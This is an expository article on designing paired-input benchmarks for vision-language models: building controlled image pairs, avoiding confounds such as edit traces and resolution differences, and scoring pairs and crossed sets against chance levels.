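# Paired-input benchmarks for auditing multimodal models: design, controls and pitfalls

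## What a paired-input benchmark is

A paired-input benchmark runs an AI model twice, keeping one input the same and changing the other. The model is usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The tester asks the same question about two different images and compares the answers. Researchers use this method to find out whether a model's answers depend on the image, and on which part of it.

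Suppose a model is asked "How many legs does this animal have?" about two images, one of an ordinary chicken and one of a chicken with three legs. If it answers "2" both times, it is right about the first image and wrong about the second, and the two answers together suggest that it gave the number of legs chickens usually have. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on this question and others like it. All five answered every question correctly on unmodified images of familiar subjects, but they were right only 1.01% of the time on birds with an extra leg. Average accuracy over the whole benchmark, which also covers altered logos, flags, game boards and optical illusions, was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers were ones that would have been correct before the alteration.

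Accuracy on ordinary pictures cannot reveal this failure. A model can answer "2" for an ordinary chicken by counting the legs, or by recognising a chicken and recalling how many legs chickens have. Both methods give the same answer on every picture of an ordinary animal, so testing ten thousand more would not show which one the model uses. The answers differ only when the picture contradicts the usual number.

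The single-image score can even mislead someone choosing between models. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents 554 image pairs in which one image has the usual number of some part and the other an unusual number (a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels). With reasoning switched off, the 16 models tested had a mean accuracy of 91.6% on the usual images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the usual images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones, compared with 64.6% for the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B.

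The altered picture is not enough by itself either, because a wrong count on a three-legged chicken might mean that the model is bad at counting or that the third leg is hard to see. Alzahrani and colleagues had evidence against both explanations. People who viewed each altered image for a few seconds got 97.5% of them right by majority vote. And 77% of the models' wrong answers on altered images were the usual number, whereas poor counting would have spread them over several numbers.

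### Fixed input, varied input and three designs

In each pair, the *fixed input* stays the same and the *varied input* changes. Here, the question *q* is fixed and the image varies, with variants *v1* and *v2*. The *gold answer* is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct for a particular combination of question and image. For the leg question, it is 2 with *v1* and 3 with *v2*. A tester can also keep the image fixed and vary the question.

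In an *answer-changing pair*, the two variants have different gold answers, so a correct model must change its answer. The chickens are such a pair. In an *answer-preserving pair*, the variants differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the fence behind the chicken, so a correct model must keep its answer. Each design can miss a fault that the other catches. A model that answers "2" to everything correctly keeps its answer on every answer-preserving pair, and a model whose answer shifts with any change to the image will often change it on answer-changing pairs.

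A *crossed set* has two questions (or captions) and two images, and the tester runs all four combinations. With yes/no questions about the two chickens, the gold answers are:

| | Ordinary chicken | Three-legged chicken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Does this bird have two legs?" | yes | no |
| "Does this bird have three legs?" | no | yes |

Each row and each column holds one "yes" and one "no". A model that uses only the question gives the same answer across a row, so it gets exactly two of the four right whatever its rule is. A model that uses only the image also gets exactly two right, as does one that always answers "yes". The last case is a practical worry, and Alzahrani and colleagues left yes/no questions out of their benchmark because vision-language models tend to answer "yes". Winoground, a benchmark for matching captions to images, has the crossed form.

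### An experiment on behaviour

In this section, *f(q, v)* is the answer that model *f* gives to question *q* about image *v*. A paired-input benchmark measures the difference between *f(q, v1)* and *f(q, v2)*, the model's answers to the same question about two images. When answers are words or options, they are either the same or different, and the *flip rate* is the share of items on which they differ. The flip rate does not measure whether either answer is right. When the output is a number, such as a count or a probability, the difference also has a size and a sign.

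A paired comparison is an experiment: the tester holds the wording constant and sets the image, so the wording cannot explain a difference between the answers. Hiring audits with matched applications use the same logic. An ordinary benchmark is closer to a survey, because each question comes with its own image, and the wording often gives away the answer. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) documented this in *Making the V in VQA Matter* for VQA, a large collection of questions about photographs. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading further gave 87% accuracy. A high score on such data might come from the images or from the wording. Many models generate answers with some randomness, so a changed answer within a pair counts as evidence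 only if it happens more often than when the tester resubmits an identical input.

The experiment needs no access to the inside of the model, so it works on commercial models that testers can reach only through an interface. However, it does not show how the model arrived at its answer. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which a vision-language model can go wrong. In a visual-representation failure, the model's internal representation of the image lacks the evidence for the correct answer. In a visual-utilization failure, the representation contains the evidence but the model does not use it. Either failure yields "2" for the three-legged chicken. Fixing the first requires a better representation of images, while fixing the second requires better use of the existing one.

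A pair of answers isn't enough to tell them apart, so researchers have to look inside the model. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tracked three models over twelve benchmarks and tried to read the answer-relevant information out of each processing layer. They could already read it out of intermediate layers, but it had little effect on the output until the final layers. When they exchanged internal states between runs, only the late states shifted the answer. *Encoded but Unused* also finds that the main bottleneck is using the evidence. Alzahrani and colleagues likewise found part of the evidence in the models' activations, and they found less attention on the counted parts when a model gave the usual number. These results suggest that models encode the evidence but fail to use it, at least in the models these researchers examined.

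Further behavioural experiments can still rule out some explanations. Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether the word "parrot" in the question prompts the model to recall facts about parrots. They replaced such names with generic words like "animal", and accuracy hardly changed. They then blurred everything in the altered images except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Recognising the subject in the picture therefore seems to cause at least some of the errors. Text in the image can also contribute. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to the altered image ("Adidas" on a logo with four stripes), accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points.

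### Where the method comes from

Linguists have long compared pairs of words that differ in a single sound to show that the sound affects meaning. Four papers between 2016 and 2020 applied this idea to tests of question-answering and language models. The models they tested are far weaker than today's and the scores are outdated, but later benchmarks still use the designs.

To build the balanced dataset VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues showed crowd workers a question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. The dataset has about 1.1 million combinations of image and question. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions (few photographs show a banana that is not yellow, for example), and in about 9% of the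 pairs the majority answer was the same for both images. Models trained on the original data did worse on the balanced set. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, which fits the suspicion that it had learned from the wording of the questions.

A second image picked from a collection differs from the first in many small ways. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) instead had crowd workers create the second variant by revising film reviews so that a negative review became positive, or the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. An older type of neural network classified 79.3% of the original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, where guessing gives 50%.

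Their other task is closer to the question-and-image case because it has two inputs. In natural language inference, a model gets a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Workers revised the premise twice, once to fit each of the two labels the original pair did not have, and left the hypothesis unchanged. Separately, they revised the hypothesis and left the premise unchanged. BERT, a language model of the time, was trained on about 500,000 original pairs. It correctly labeled 90.4% of original pairs, 74.3% of pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% of pairs with a revised premise.

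A network that got only the hypothesis scored 69.0% on the original data and 15.4% on the revised premises, far below the 34.6% that comes from always choosing the most common label. Because the network isn't given the premise, its answer stays the same when the premise changes. When that answer is right for the original premise, which happens 69% of the time, it must be wrong for both revised premises. In the other 31% of cases, it is right for one of the two. Its expected accuracy on the revised premises is therefore half of 31%, or 15.5%, almost exactly the observed 15.4%.

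Kaushik and colleagues wanted better training data as well as better tests. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used the approach only for evaluation. They asked the people who know a dataset best, ideally its authors, to make small edits to test items that usually change the gold answer. An item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. They did this for ten datasets, including NLVR2, in which a model reads a sentence about two photographs and decides whether the sentence is true. The editors either changed the sentence ("two dogs" to "three dogs") and kept the photographs, or replaced a photograph and kept the sentence. This is close to a crossed set but lacks the combination of the new sentence and the new photograph. The model they tested, LXMERT, scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items.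 It answered every item correctly, including the original, in only 30.1% of the contrast sets.

Gardner and colleagues also noted an asymmetry that holds for all pairs. A failure shows that the model goes wrong somewhere close to the original item, but a success shows much less, because nobody can write out every small edit that might have caused an error.

All three papers rely on gold answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes CheckList, a testing method in which two of the test types specify only how two outputs should relate, so they can run on unlabelled text. An *invariance test* makes a change that should leave the output alone, as in an answer-preserving pair. A *directional test* makes a change that should push the output a certain way, or at least not the other way. The paper applies both to Google's commercial service for rating the sentiment of a text.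 Changing only a place name in tweets to an airline (such as "Cuba" to "Canada") changed the predicted sentiment in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame." to the end of tweets made the rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When a model answers differently for two images, an auditor may claim that the answer changed, that it changed in the right direction, or that it changed because of the relevant detail. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

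Once random variation has been ruled out, a flip rate shows that the answer changed, but it can be much higher than the share of pairs answered correctly. HieCoAtt, one of the models that Goyal and colleagues trained on the original VQA data, gave different answers to the two images in 40.1% of pairs but was right on both in only 13.5%. So in at least 26.6% of pairs, the answer changed and one or both answers were wrong. Training the same model on the balanced data raised the share of changed answers by 10.5 points and the share of fully correct pairs by 4.2 points, so looking only at changed answers would have made the improvement seem more than twice as large as it was.

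What counts as a change in the right direction depends on the benchmark. Suppose a model answers "2" for the ordinary chicken and "4" for the three-legged one. It would pass a directional test, because its count went up as it should, but fail a benchmark with gold answers, because the second answer should be "3". When answers have no order, such as the names of sports, the only change in the right direction is to the gold answer.

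A model that answers "2" and then "3" may still have done so for the wrong reason. In the animal images of Vo and colleagues, every edit adds exactly one leg, so a model could get all of them right with the rule "if the picture looks manipulated, give the usual number plus one". The models of 2025 clearly had no such rule, since their accuracy on the altered birds was near 1%, but a later model that scores well on these images might have learned a similar one. The rule would work less well on CounterCount, because some of its edits remove parts and others add several. The models tested on CounterCount also did worst on removals, giving the usual number in 64–67% of those cases, against 22–36% for additions.

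Edits can leave traces that a model can detect. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the premises and hypotheses, it did about as well as always choosing the more common class, so the traces depend on the material and on how people edit it.

The remedy is to compare the edit with one of the same kind in a part of the image that doesn't affect the answer. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which its authors describe as "a behavioral diagnostic, not a mechanistic test", compares edits that change the gold answer with edits of matching size in irrelevant parts of the image. For the chicken, the tester would alter a leg-sized patch of grass. If the model's answer changes as often after the grass edit as after the leg edit, the change is no evidence that the model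 counted legs.

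## Building the variants

A benchmark builder can get the second image of a pair by finding it among existing pictures, drawing both images with a program, altering the first image with an image generator, or changing something in a real scene and photographing it again. The method determines how much else changes besides the detail the question is about.

### Mining natural images

Goyal and colleagues paid people to look through similar photographs for a suitable second image. *NaturalBench* (2024) automates most of that search. It starts from captioned photographs, mainly from the Flickr30K collection, and uses CLIP, a model that computes a score *S(i, t)* for how well image *i* fits text *t*.

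CLIP correctly matches two photographs, *i0* and *i1*, with their captions, *t0* and *t1*, if *S(i0, t0)* and *S(i1, t1)* are both higher than *S(i0, t1)* and *S(i1, t0)*, where *S* is CLIP's similarity score for a photograph and a caption. If a wrong combination outscores a right one, the photographs are probably similar in appearance and meaning, which makes them good candidates for a pair. The builders collected such mismatches from CLIP and a second model, BLIP-2, and kept about 2,000 pairs. Annotators then discarded about 800 in which one caption fitted both photographs.

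ChatGPT next received the two captions and wrote two questions, one with the answer "yes" for the first caption and "no" for the second, the other with the answers reversed. The two photographs and two questions form a crossed set. Some sets have multiple-choice questions instead. Captions leave things out, so a question written from them can fail on the photographs. For example, the answer to "Is the motorcyclist wearing a red and white uniform?" was "yes" for both. To catch such failures, two annotators checked every combination of image and question, choosing between the two candidate answers and "Unanswerable". The builders kept a combination only if both annotators agreed on the correct answer. Otherwise, ChatGPT wrote new questions, up to three times.

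With a second photograph collection, this produced 7,600 combinations in English, or 1,900 crossed sets. Besides ordinary accuracy, *NaturalBench* reports three scores. *Question accuracy* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly for both images. *Image accuracy* is the share of images for which it answers both questions correctly. *Group accuracy* is the share of crossed sets for which it answers all four combinations correctly. The human scores come from three people who had not worked on the questions.

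| | Accuracy (%) | Question accuracy (%) | Image accuracy (%) | Group accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| o3 (2025) | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B (2024) | 79.9 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 36.9 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

The best model scored 11 points below people on single answers and 37 points below on whole sets. These results are from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better.

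Question accuracy was lower than image accuracy for all but one of the models tested, mainly because models tended to repeat an answer when only the image changed. The builders then used the probability that a model gave to each candidate answer. For each question, they moved the threshold between the two answers until the model had to answer differently for the two images. This raised GPT-4o's question accuracy from 65.0% to 94.0%. GPT-4o therefore usually gave "yes" a higher probability for the right image than for the wrong one, but the difference was often too small to change its answer. The correction can't be used in practice because it requires knowing that the two answers differ.

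Mining controls the wording and the gold answers and uses real photographs, but almost everything else about the images can vary, so a tester can't tell which difference made a model change its answer. Many of the models tested on *NaturalBench* also use a version of CLIP to process images, and pairs chosen because CLIP mixes them up may be harder for these models than for models with a different image encoder. Mining mainly requires annotators' time, including time spent on pairs they reject. It can only find what someone has photographed, so it yields few images of things like three-legged chickens.

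### Mining video pairs

The same approach works with a video as the varied input, but video adds its own shortcuts. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, points out that many questions about videos can be answered from one frame or from static appearance. If a glass is on a table in one video and on the floor in the other, a model can tell them apart from a single frame. To test understanding of motion, a pair needs two videos that look alike frame by frame but differ in what happens.

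Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025), in *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, built a benchmark of 55,000 multiple-choice items on this principle. Each item has a partner with a similar video, the same question and the opposite answer. The items draw on nine sources, including first-person videos, recordings of robots handling objects, and tests of intuitive physics from cognitive science. The pairing was automated, according to the public *Leaderboard* kept by Meta FAIR, the research group behind the benchmark.

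A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos in each pair. A model that ignores the video gives the same answer twice and scores zero, compared with 25% for random guessing. People scored 92.9%, and the best open-source model at the time scored 40.2%.

That last figure no longer represents the field. *No Place to Hide* (2026) tests models on video pairs with controlled backgrounds, and Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 reached a large fraction of the human scores on the three measures compared. The two benchmarks use different videos and scoring, so we can't infer from the newer result how these models would score on Krojer and colleagues' pairs.

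### Rendering from a symbolic scene

A program can draw both images from a description of the scene, such as a list of block sizes and coordinates. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, used such programs to make GRIP, a benchmark with 100,000 images and 600,000 questions in 34 domains, including gear trains, cube nets and stacks of blocks. The program computes the answer from the same coordinates it uses to draw the images, so nobody has to label anything.

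GRIP doesn't contain answer-changing pairs of images, but a generator like this makes them easy to build. Suppose the question is whether a stack of blocks will tip over. The tester takes a stable stack, moves one block sideways until the computed answer changes, and redraws the scene with the same colours, sizes and background. Only the pixels the block covers in either image will differ. IntPhys 2 applies the idea to simulated videos. According to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), each scene comes as four clips, two physically possible and two impossible.

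The computed answer can be exact but impossible to read from the picture. If a stack tips because one block is a fraction of a pixel too far to the left, neither a person nor a model can see the offset. The GRIP generator therefore rejects scenes too close to the boundary between two answers and records the distance to the boundary for the rest. Testers can also use that distance to compare pairs that differ by a wide margin with pairs that differ by a narrow one, and find where a model stops detecting the difference.

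Most of the work comes at the start, because every domain needs its own program. After that, generating more images takes little effort. The images are less realistic than photographs, however, and Jawaid and colleagues warn against treating GRIP scores as an estimate of how a model would perform in the physical world. A model that reads drawn blocks well may still fail on a photograph of a cluttered shelf.

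### Editing with an image generator

Image generators can now change a photograph on instruction, for instance by replacing seagulls with pigeons. This keeps most of the original photograph and can create scenes that nobody has photographed. However, the generator produces a new picture and may alter things the instruction didn't mention.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) has an automatic check for this. Software identifies the object to be changed from the edit instruction and outlines it in the image. The outline, or *mask*, comes from the edited image when the edit adds an object, since the original doesn't contain it, and from the original when the edit removes or modifies one. A pair passes only if enough has changed inside the mask and little has changed outside it. The check compares the colours, edges and local structure of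 the two images, and tolerates slight distortions of the whole picture.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler filter. A vision-language model picks a small object, an image editor removes it, and the pipeline rejects the pair if too many pixels have changed. This catches edits that redraw the whole scene. But the filter counts changed pixels regardless of location, so it can miss a small stray change elsewhere in the image.

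Where the question allows a choice, recolouring an object leaves fewer other explanations for a changed answer than removing it does. To remove a cup, the generator has to invent the part of the table that the cup was hiding and should also remove the cup's shadow, but recolouring requires neither change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* includes a recoloured set in which the object keeps its shape and position.

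Each edit takes little work, and most of the effort goes into rejecting bad ones. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VS-Bench, a set of 800 pairs made from mathematics and other exam-like questions. Annotators specified each change and sent the generator corrections until the image was good enough.

### Photographing the scene twice

The tester can also set up a scene, photograph it, change one thing and photograph it again. Neither picture is edited, and both go through the same camera and processing. If the camera is on a tripod and the focus, exposure and white balance are fixed, the background will be nearly identical in both.

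When a tester changes one thing in a scene and photographs it again, the rest of the picture won't be identical. An object that moves takes its shadow and reflections with it, and daylight changes between shots. Automatic exposure is a particular problem because swapping a black cup for a white one makes the camera darken the whole picture. If the tester photographs one arrangement repeatedly and then the other, any drift in the light coincides with the change being tested. Alternating between the arrangements avoids this and also yields several photographs of each arrangement, which can be matched with one another as answer-preserving pairs.

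This is the slowest way to build a large benchmark, and it only works for things that someone can physically arrange, such as cups on a table. It can't be used to add a fracture to a patient's X-ray.

### Differences that nobody intended

Some unintended differences are invisible to people but still affect a model. A vision-language model cuts an image into patches and turns them into *image tokens*, the units it processes. In many models, a larger image gives more tokens. If a model makes one token from every square of 28 by 28 pixels, an image 1,120 pixels wide and high gives 1,600 tokens, while an edited version 1,008 pixels wide and high gives 1,296. The model then receives two images that differ in how they are divided as well as in the edited detail. Shi and colleagues gave both images in each pair the same resolution for this reason.

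Compression can differ too. If the original is an old JPEG and the edited version is a new PNG, the two have different patterns of fine noise across the whole image. Edits can leave a blurred seam where the new region meets the old one. Generators also have a style, and may make the picture smoother or more colourful than the original photograph.

Treating both images alike can reduce most of this. The tester saves them in the same format, at the same size and with the same compression. It also helps to run the original through the generator with an instruction to change something harmless, so that both images have been edited.

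The most damaging difference between variants is one that correlates with the answer. Suppose every pair starts from a photograph with a dog, the generator removes the dog, and the question is "Is there a dog in this picture?" The gold answer is "yes" for every original and "no" for every edited image. A model that can detect edited images could answer every question correctly without being able to recognise a dog.

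Adding the reverse question ("Is this picture free of dogs?") balances the "yes" and "no" answers but doesn't solve the problem, because every edited image still has no dog. The generator has to remove a dog in half of the pairs and add one to a photograph without a dog in the other half. Edited images and originals then contain a dog equally often, so knowing that an image is edited no longer helps a model answer. The three-legged chickens of Vo and colleagues can't easily be balanced like this, because there are no natural photographs of three-legged chickens to start from. In such cases the tester can at least edit both images, for example by changing the colour of the ordinary chicken's feathers.

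When both images in a pair are rendered, neither is an edited version of the other, but the answers can still be unbalanced. In GRIP, always giving the most frequent answer for each question type in each domain scores an average of 34.2% on the questions put to the commercially hosted models. Four of these ten models scored within 13 points of that. A builder who controls the generator can set how often each answer occurs, and should do so before producing the images.

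### Checking the pairs

Builders often report how similar the two images in a pair are, using one or more of three measures. *SSIM* compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows across the two images and averages the results. Identical images score 1. *LPIPS* measures how far apart a neural network's internal activations are for the two images, so a lower score means they are more similar. *CLIP similarity* compares CLIP's representations of the two images, which mostly reflect their subject matter. The pairs in VS-Bench average 0.86 on SSIM, 0.14 on LPIPS and 0.95 on CLIP similarity.

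You can't tell from any of these averages whether the right thing changed. If an edit completely alters 2% of a picture and leaves the rest untouched, so that SSIM is 0 in the altered part and 1 elsewhere, the average is 0.98. If the edit instead fails to remove the detail and the generator slightly softens the whole picture, SSIM might be 0.95 everywhere. Sorting pairs by SSIM would favor the good edit here, but requiring a score above 0.9 would accept both. Measuring the change separately inside and outside a mask distinguishes the two cases.

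LPIPS shares this weakness. *A²-Edit* (2026), a paper on an image-editing method, warns that LPIPS, CLIP-based similarity and related measures also often miss artifacts at boundaries and errors in local structure. It adds a vision-language model, Gemini-3, as a judge of edit quality. Replacing human judges with such a model is risky in a benchmark that tests vision-language models, because the judge may miss the same details as the models under test.

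CLIP similarity is the least suited to fine detail. A high CLIP score shows that two images have roughly the same subject, but gives little information about whether one has an extra leg. The mining procedure of *NaturalBench* depends on CLIP mixing up photographs that people can easily tell apart.

A more direct way to look for traces of editing is to train a classifier to find them, as Kaushik and colleagues did for their revised film reviews. The builder trains a small image model on some of the pairs to identify edited images, then tests it on pairs made from other photographs. If it is right about half the time, it has found no usable trace. An image classifier could also succeed by learning from the content, for example that chickens with three legs are always edited. The builder can avoid this by covering the edited region, though that also hides the seam, or by including edits that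 leave the content ordinary. Even a clear positive result shows only that a trace exists, and the models under test may not use it.

Human annotators are needed to check that each image matches its gold answer. An annotator who knows that the second image is the edited one will look for the change and find it, so each annotator should see only one member of a pair, in random order with other images, without being told that some are edited. They answer the benchmark's own question or say that it can't be answered. If people do much worse on the edited images, the edits are unclear and a model's errors on them are weak evidence against the model.

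The builder can run a similar comparison with models. Shi and colleagues tested each model separately on the original and edited images, and its accuracy on the two sets differed by 0.1 to 6.3 points. These results rule out a large difference in difficulty between the sets, but they can't show that any particular pair is sound.

### How strong a change should be

If a change is too weak to see, a model that doesn't react to it has done nothing wrong. If it is strong enough to destroy the evidence, a wrong answer is equally uninformative. Jawaid and colleagues dealt with both problems before they queried any model. They wanted to know whether visual noise lowers accuracy on GRIP, so they added grain of three strengths to 680 images. (The strengths, 15, 25 and 40, are standard deviations on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.)

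For each of the 34 domains, they drew one scene without noise and at each of the three noise strengths, which made 136 conditions. They labelled a condition readable if a person could still get the information needed to answer the question, and unreadable otherwise. The test program was set to stop if a label was missing and to exclude unreadable conditions, but all 136 were readable.

The check used only one scene per domain, while the test used 20, so a scene with unusually fine lines could have become unreadable without anyone noticing. The inspectors also saw the noisy versions next to the clean one, which makes it easier to recognize what a noisy picture contains. Showing the noisy version alone would be stricter.

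For each image, the program generated one random noise pattern and used it at every strength, multiplying it by a larger number each time. If each strength had used a new pattern, a model might have done worse at 40 than at 25 only because a dark speck fell on an important line. The pattern was the same in all three colour channels, so it added no coloured dots that a model could mistake for content. The program saved the results without lossy compression.

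The noise still darkens white areas, because a pixel can't be brighter than white and the program cuts off the upper half of the noise there. At strength 40, these areas darken by about 16 brightness levels on average, so the three conditions differ slightly in overall brightness as well as in grain.

Accuracy fell by at most 6.1 points (Claude Opus 5) between no noise and the strongest noise, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1 points. Because people could read the images, these small drops suggest that the models' many errors on GRIP have little to do with how clearly the images are drawn. Without the readability check, the small drops could equally have meant that the noise was too faint to matter, and large drops could have meant that the noise had covered up the answer.

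Noise should not change the correct answer. When a pair is meant to change the answer, people must be able to see the changed detail at the size the model receives. Many models shrink large images before processing them, so an extra leg that is obvious in a 4,000-pixel photograph may be a few pixels wide by the time it reaches the model. Annotators should therefore see the reduced version.

### The same words as text and as an image

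Some pairs keep the content the same and change only the medium. For example, a model can receive a passage as text or as an image of that text, such as a screenshot or a scanned page. A correct model should give the same answer to both, so this is an answer-preserving pair. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) tested 13 models this way, using passages that contradict what the model would otherwise answer.

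They first asked each model a question five times without any passage and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. Then they supplied a passage that supported a different answer, either as text or as an image, and asked three times. A model counted as following the passage only if all three replies gave the passage's answer. If *F_I* is the share of questions on which it followed the image and *F_T* the share on which it followed the text, the gap is

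*G* = 100 × (*F_I* − *F_T*) / (*F_I* + *F_T*).

A model that follows the image 60% of the time and the text 40% of the time has a gap (*G*) of 20, and so does a model that follows them 6% and 4% of the time. *G* therefore measures relative preference, not how often a model follows passages at all.

On each of the two datasets, nine of the 13 models followed the image more often than the text, whereas earlier work had mostly found that models give more weight to text. For many models the preference was slight, with gaps below 5, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 42.86 on one dataset, so it followed the image two and a half times as often as the text. GPT-4o preferred the image on one dataset and the text on the other.

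The results became more erratic when the models received two passages together, one as text and one as an image, which contradicted both each other and the model's own answer. On one dataset, reversing the order of the passages changed the preference of eight of the 13 models. InternVL3-8B had a gap of −93 when the image came first and +59 when the text came first, so it mostly followed whichever passage came last. An auditor who tried only one order would have mistaken this effect for a strong, stable preference for text or for images.

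Lee and colleagues also tested whether the look of the rendered page matters. Printing all the text in red or on a yellow background changed the gap only a little, but doing this to just the words that contained the answer changed it much more. So the main findings don't seem to depend on an arbitrary choice of font or colour, but emphasis within the page has to stay constant across a pair. For example, a screenshot with a highlighted sentence is not equivalent to the plain text of the same page.

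Even a plain page changes more than the medium, because the model has to read the letters and the passage takes up a different number of tokens. The way software resizes and divides the image also matters. When Lee and colleagues prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA-v1.6 does, keeping the passages and model weights the same, Qwen2.5-VL's gap went from 9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's −34.92. The reverse swap moved LLaVA's gap by only four points, so image preparation explains at most part of the difference between the two models. Still, two images with the same content can get different answers because of resizing that happens after the pair is built.

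## Scoring pairs and knowing the chance level

Guessing gives a pair accuracy of 25% on yes/no questions, but with ten answer options, 25% would be far above chance. To interpret a score, a tester has to know what a model would get with a simple strategy that ignores the image.

### What simple strategies score

In an answer-changing pair, the correct answer differs between the two images, so a model that always gives the same answer can be right about at most one of them, and its pair accuracy is zero. On yes/no questions, it is right about exactly one image in every pair, so its per-image accuracy is 50%.

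A model that picks one of the *k* options at random, independently for each image, is right about each image with probability 1/*k* and about both with probability 1/*k*². It picks the same option for both images with probability 1/*k*, so its flip rate is 1 − 1/*k*.

A guesser can also favour one answer. If it answers "yes" with probability *p* whatever the image shows, it gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), because it must answer "yes" to one particular image and "no" to the other. This probability is 25% when *p* is one half and lower for any other value.

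| Strategy | Per-image accuracy (%) | Pair accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "yes" | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing "yes" 90% of the time | 50 | 9 | 18 |
| Guessing between 2 options | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Guessing among 4 options | 25 | 6.25 | 75 |
| Guessing among 10 options | 10 | 1 | 90 |

As the number of options grows, a model that guesses at random changes its answer more often and is right less often. With ten options, it would change its answer 90% of the time, so a 90% flip rate is no evidence that a model used any information from the images.

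Real models come close to these strategies. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports an audit of eight systems on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. One model answered "yes" regardless of the image, and another changed its answers without following the correct label. The second model would look better than the first if judged by flip rate alone.

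### The yes/no identity

When only two answers are possible, per-image accuracy, pair accuracy and flip rate depend on one another. A model that gives the same answer to both images of an answer-changing pair is right about exactly one. If it changes its answer, it is right about both or wrong about both. So

per-image accuracy = pair accuracy + ½ × same-answer rate,

and the flip rate is 1 minus the same-answer rate.

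Suppose a model answers 200 pairs. It is right about both images in 110 pairs, gives the same answer to both in 70 and is wrong about both in 20. Its pair accuracy is 55%, its same-answer rate is 35% and its flip rate is 65%. It gets 2 × 110 + 70 = 290 of the 400 answers right, or 72.5%, which equals the pair accuracy plus half the same-answer rate.

A model with a per-image accuracy of 72.5% could have a pair accuracy as low as 45%, if it was never wrong about both images, or as high as 72.5%, if it never repeated an answer. The per-image accuracy and the flip rate together determine the pair accuracy exactly. Similarly, the flip rate can be calculated from the two accuracies. GPT-4o's accuracy of 81.6% and question accuracy of 64.4% on NaturalBench imply that it repeated its answer on about 34% of the questions and was wrong about both images on only about 1%.

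It also helps to look at the pairs in which the model's answer changed. The example has 130 of these, and the model was right in 110, or 85%. A model that changed its answer at random would be right in half of them.

The identity fails when a third answer is possible. The model that answers "2" and then "4" about the two chickens has changed its answer but is right only once. "I can't tell" and replies that the scoring program can't read are also third answers. Counting such replies as ordinary answers raises the flip rate, so it's better to report them separately.

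### Winoground and its three scores

Some models, such as CLIP, output similarity scores instead of answering questions. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defined scores for crossed sets of this kind, and several later benchmarks use these scores.

Each of Winoground's 400 items has two photographs and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model that registers only which words occur can't tell the captions apart. Four experts wrote the captions and chose the photographs. The model gives each of the four combinations a similarity score:

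| | "a mug in some grass" | "some grass in a mug" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of a mug in grass | *a* | *b* |
| Photograph of grass in a mug | *c* | *d* |

The correct combinations are *a* and *d*. An item counts towards the *text score* if the model scores the right caption above the wrong one for each photograph (*a* > *b* and *d* > *c*). It counts towards the *image score* if the model scores the right photograph above the wrong one for each caption (*a* > *c* and *d* > *b*). It counts towards the *group score* if all four inequalities hold.

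To find the chance levels, suppose the four numbers are random and independent. Then *a* > *b* has probability 1/2, and so does *d* > *c*. The two comparisons share no numbers, so both hold with probability 1/4. The same argument gives 1/4 for the image score.

The chance level of the group score is 1/6, or 16.7%. All four inequalities hold exactly when *a* and *d* are the two largest of the four numbers, and under random scoring each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the two largest. Multiplying the 1/4 chance levels of the text and image scores would give the wrong answer, because both scores use the same four numbers. For a crossed set with four separate yes/no answers, the chance level is 1/16, or 6.25%, so a result of 12% would be above chance on NaturalBench and below it on Winoground.

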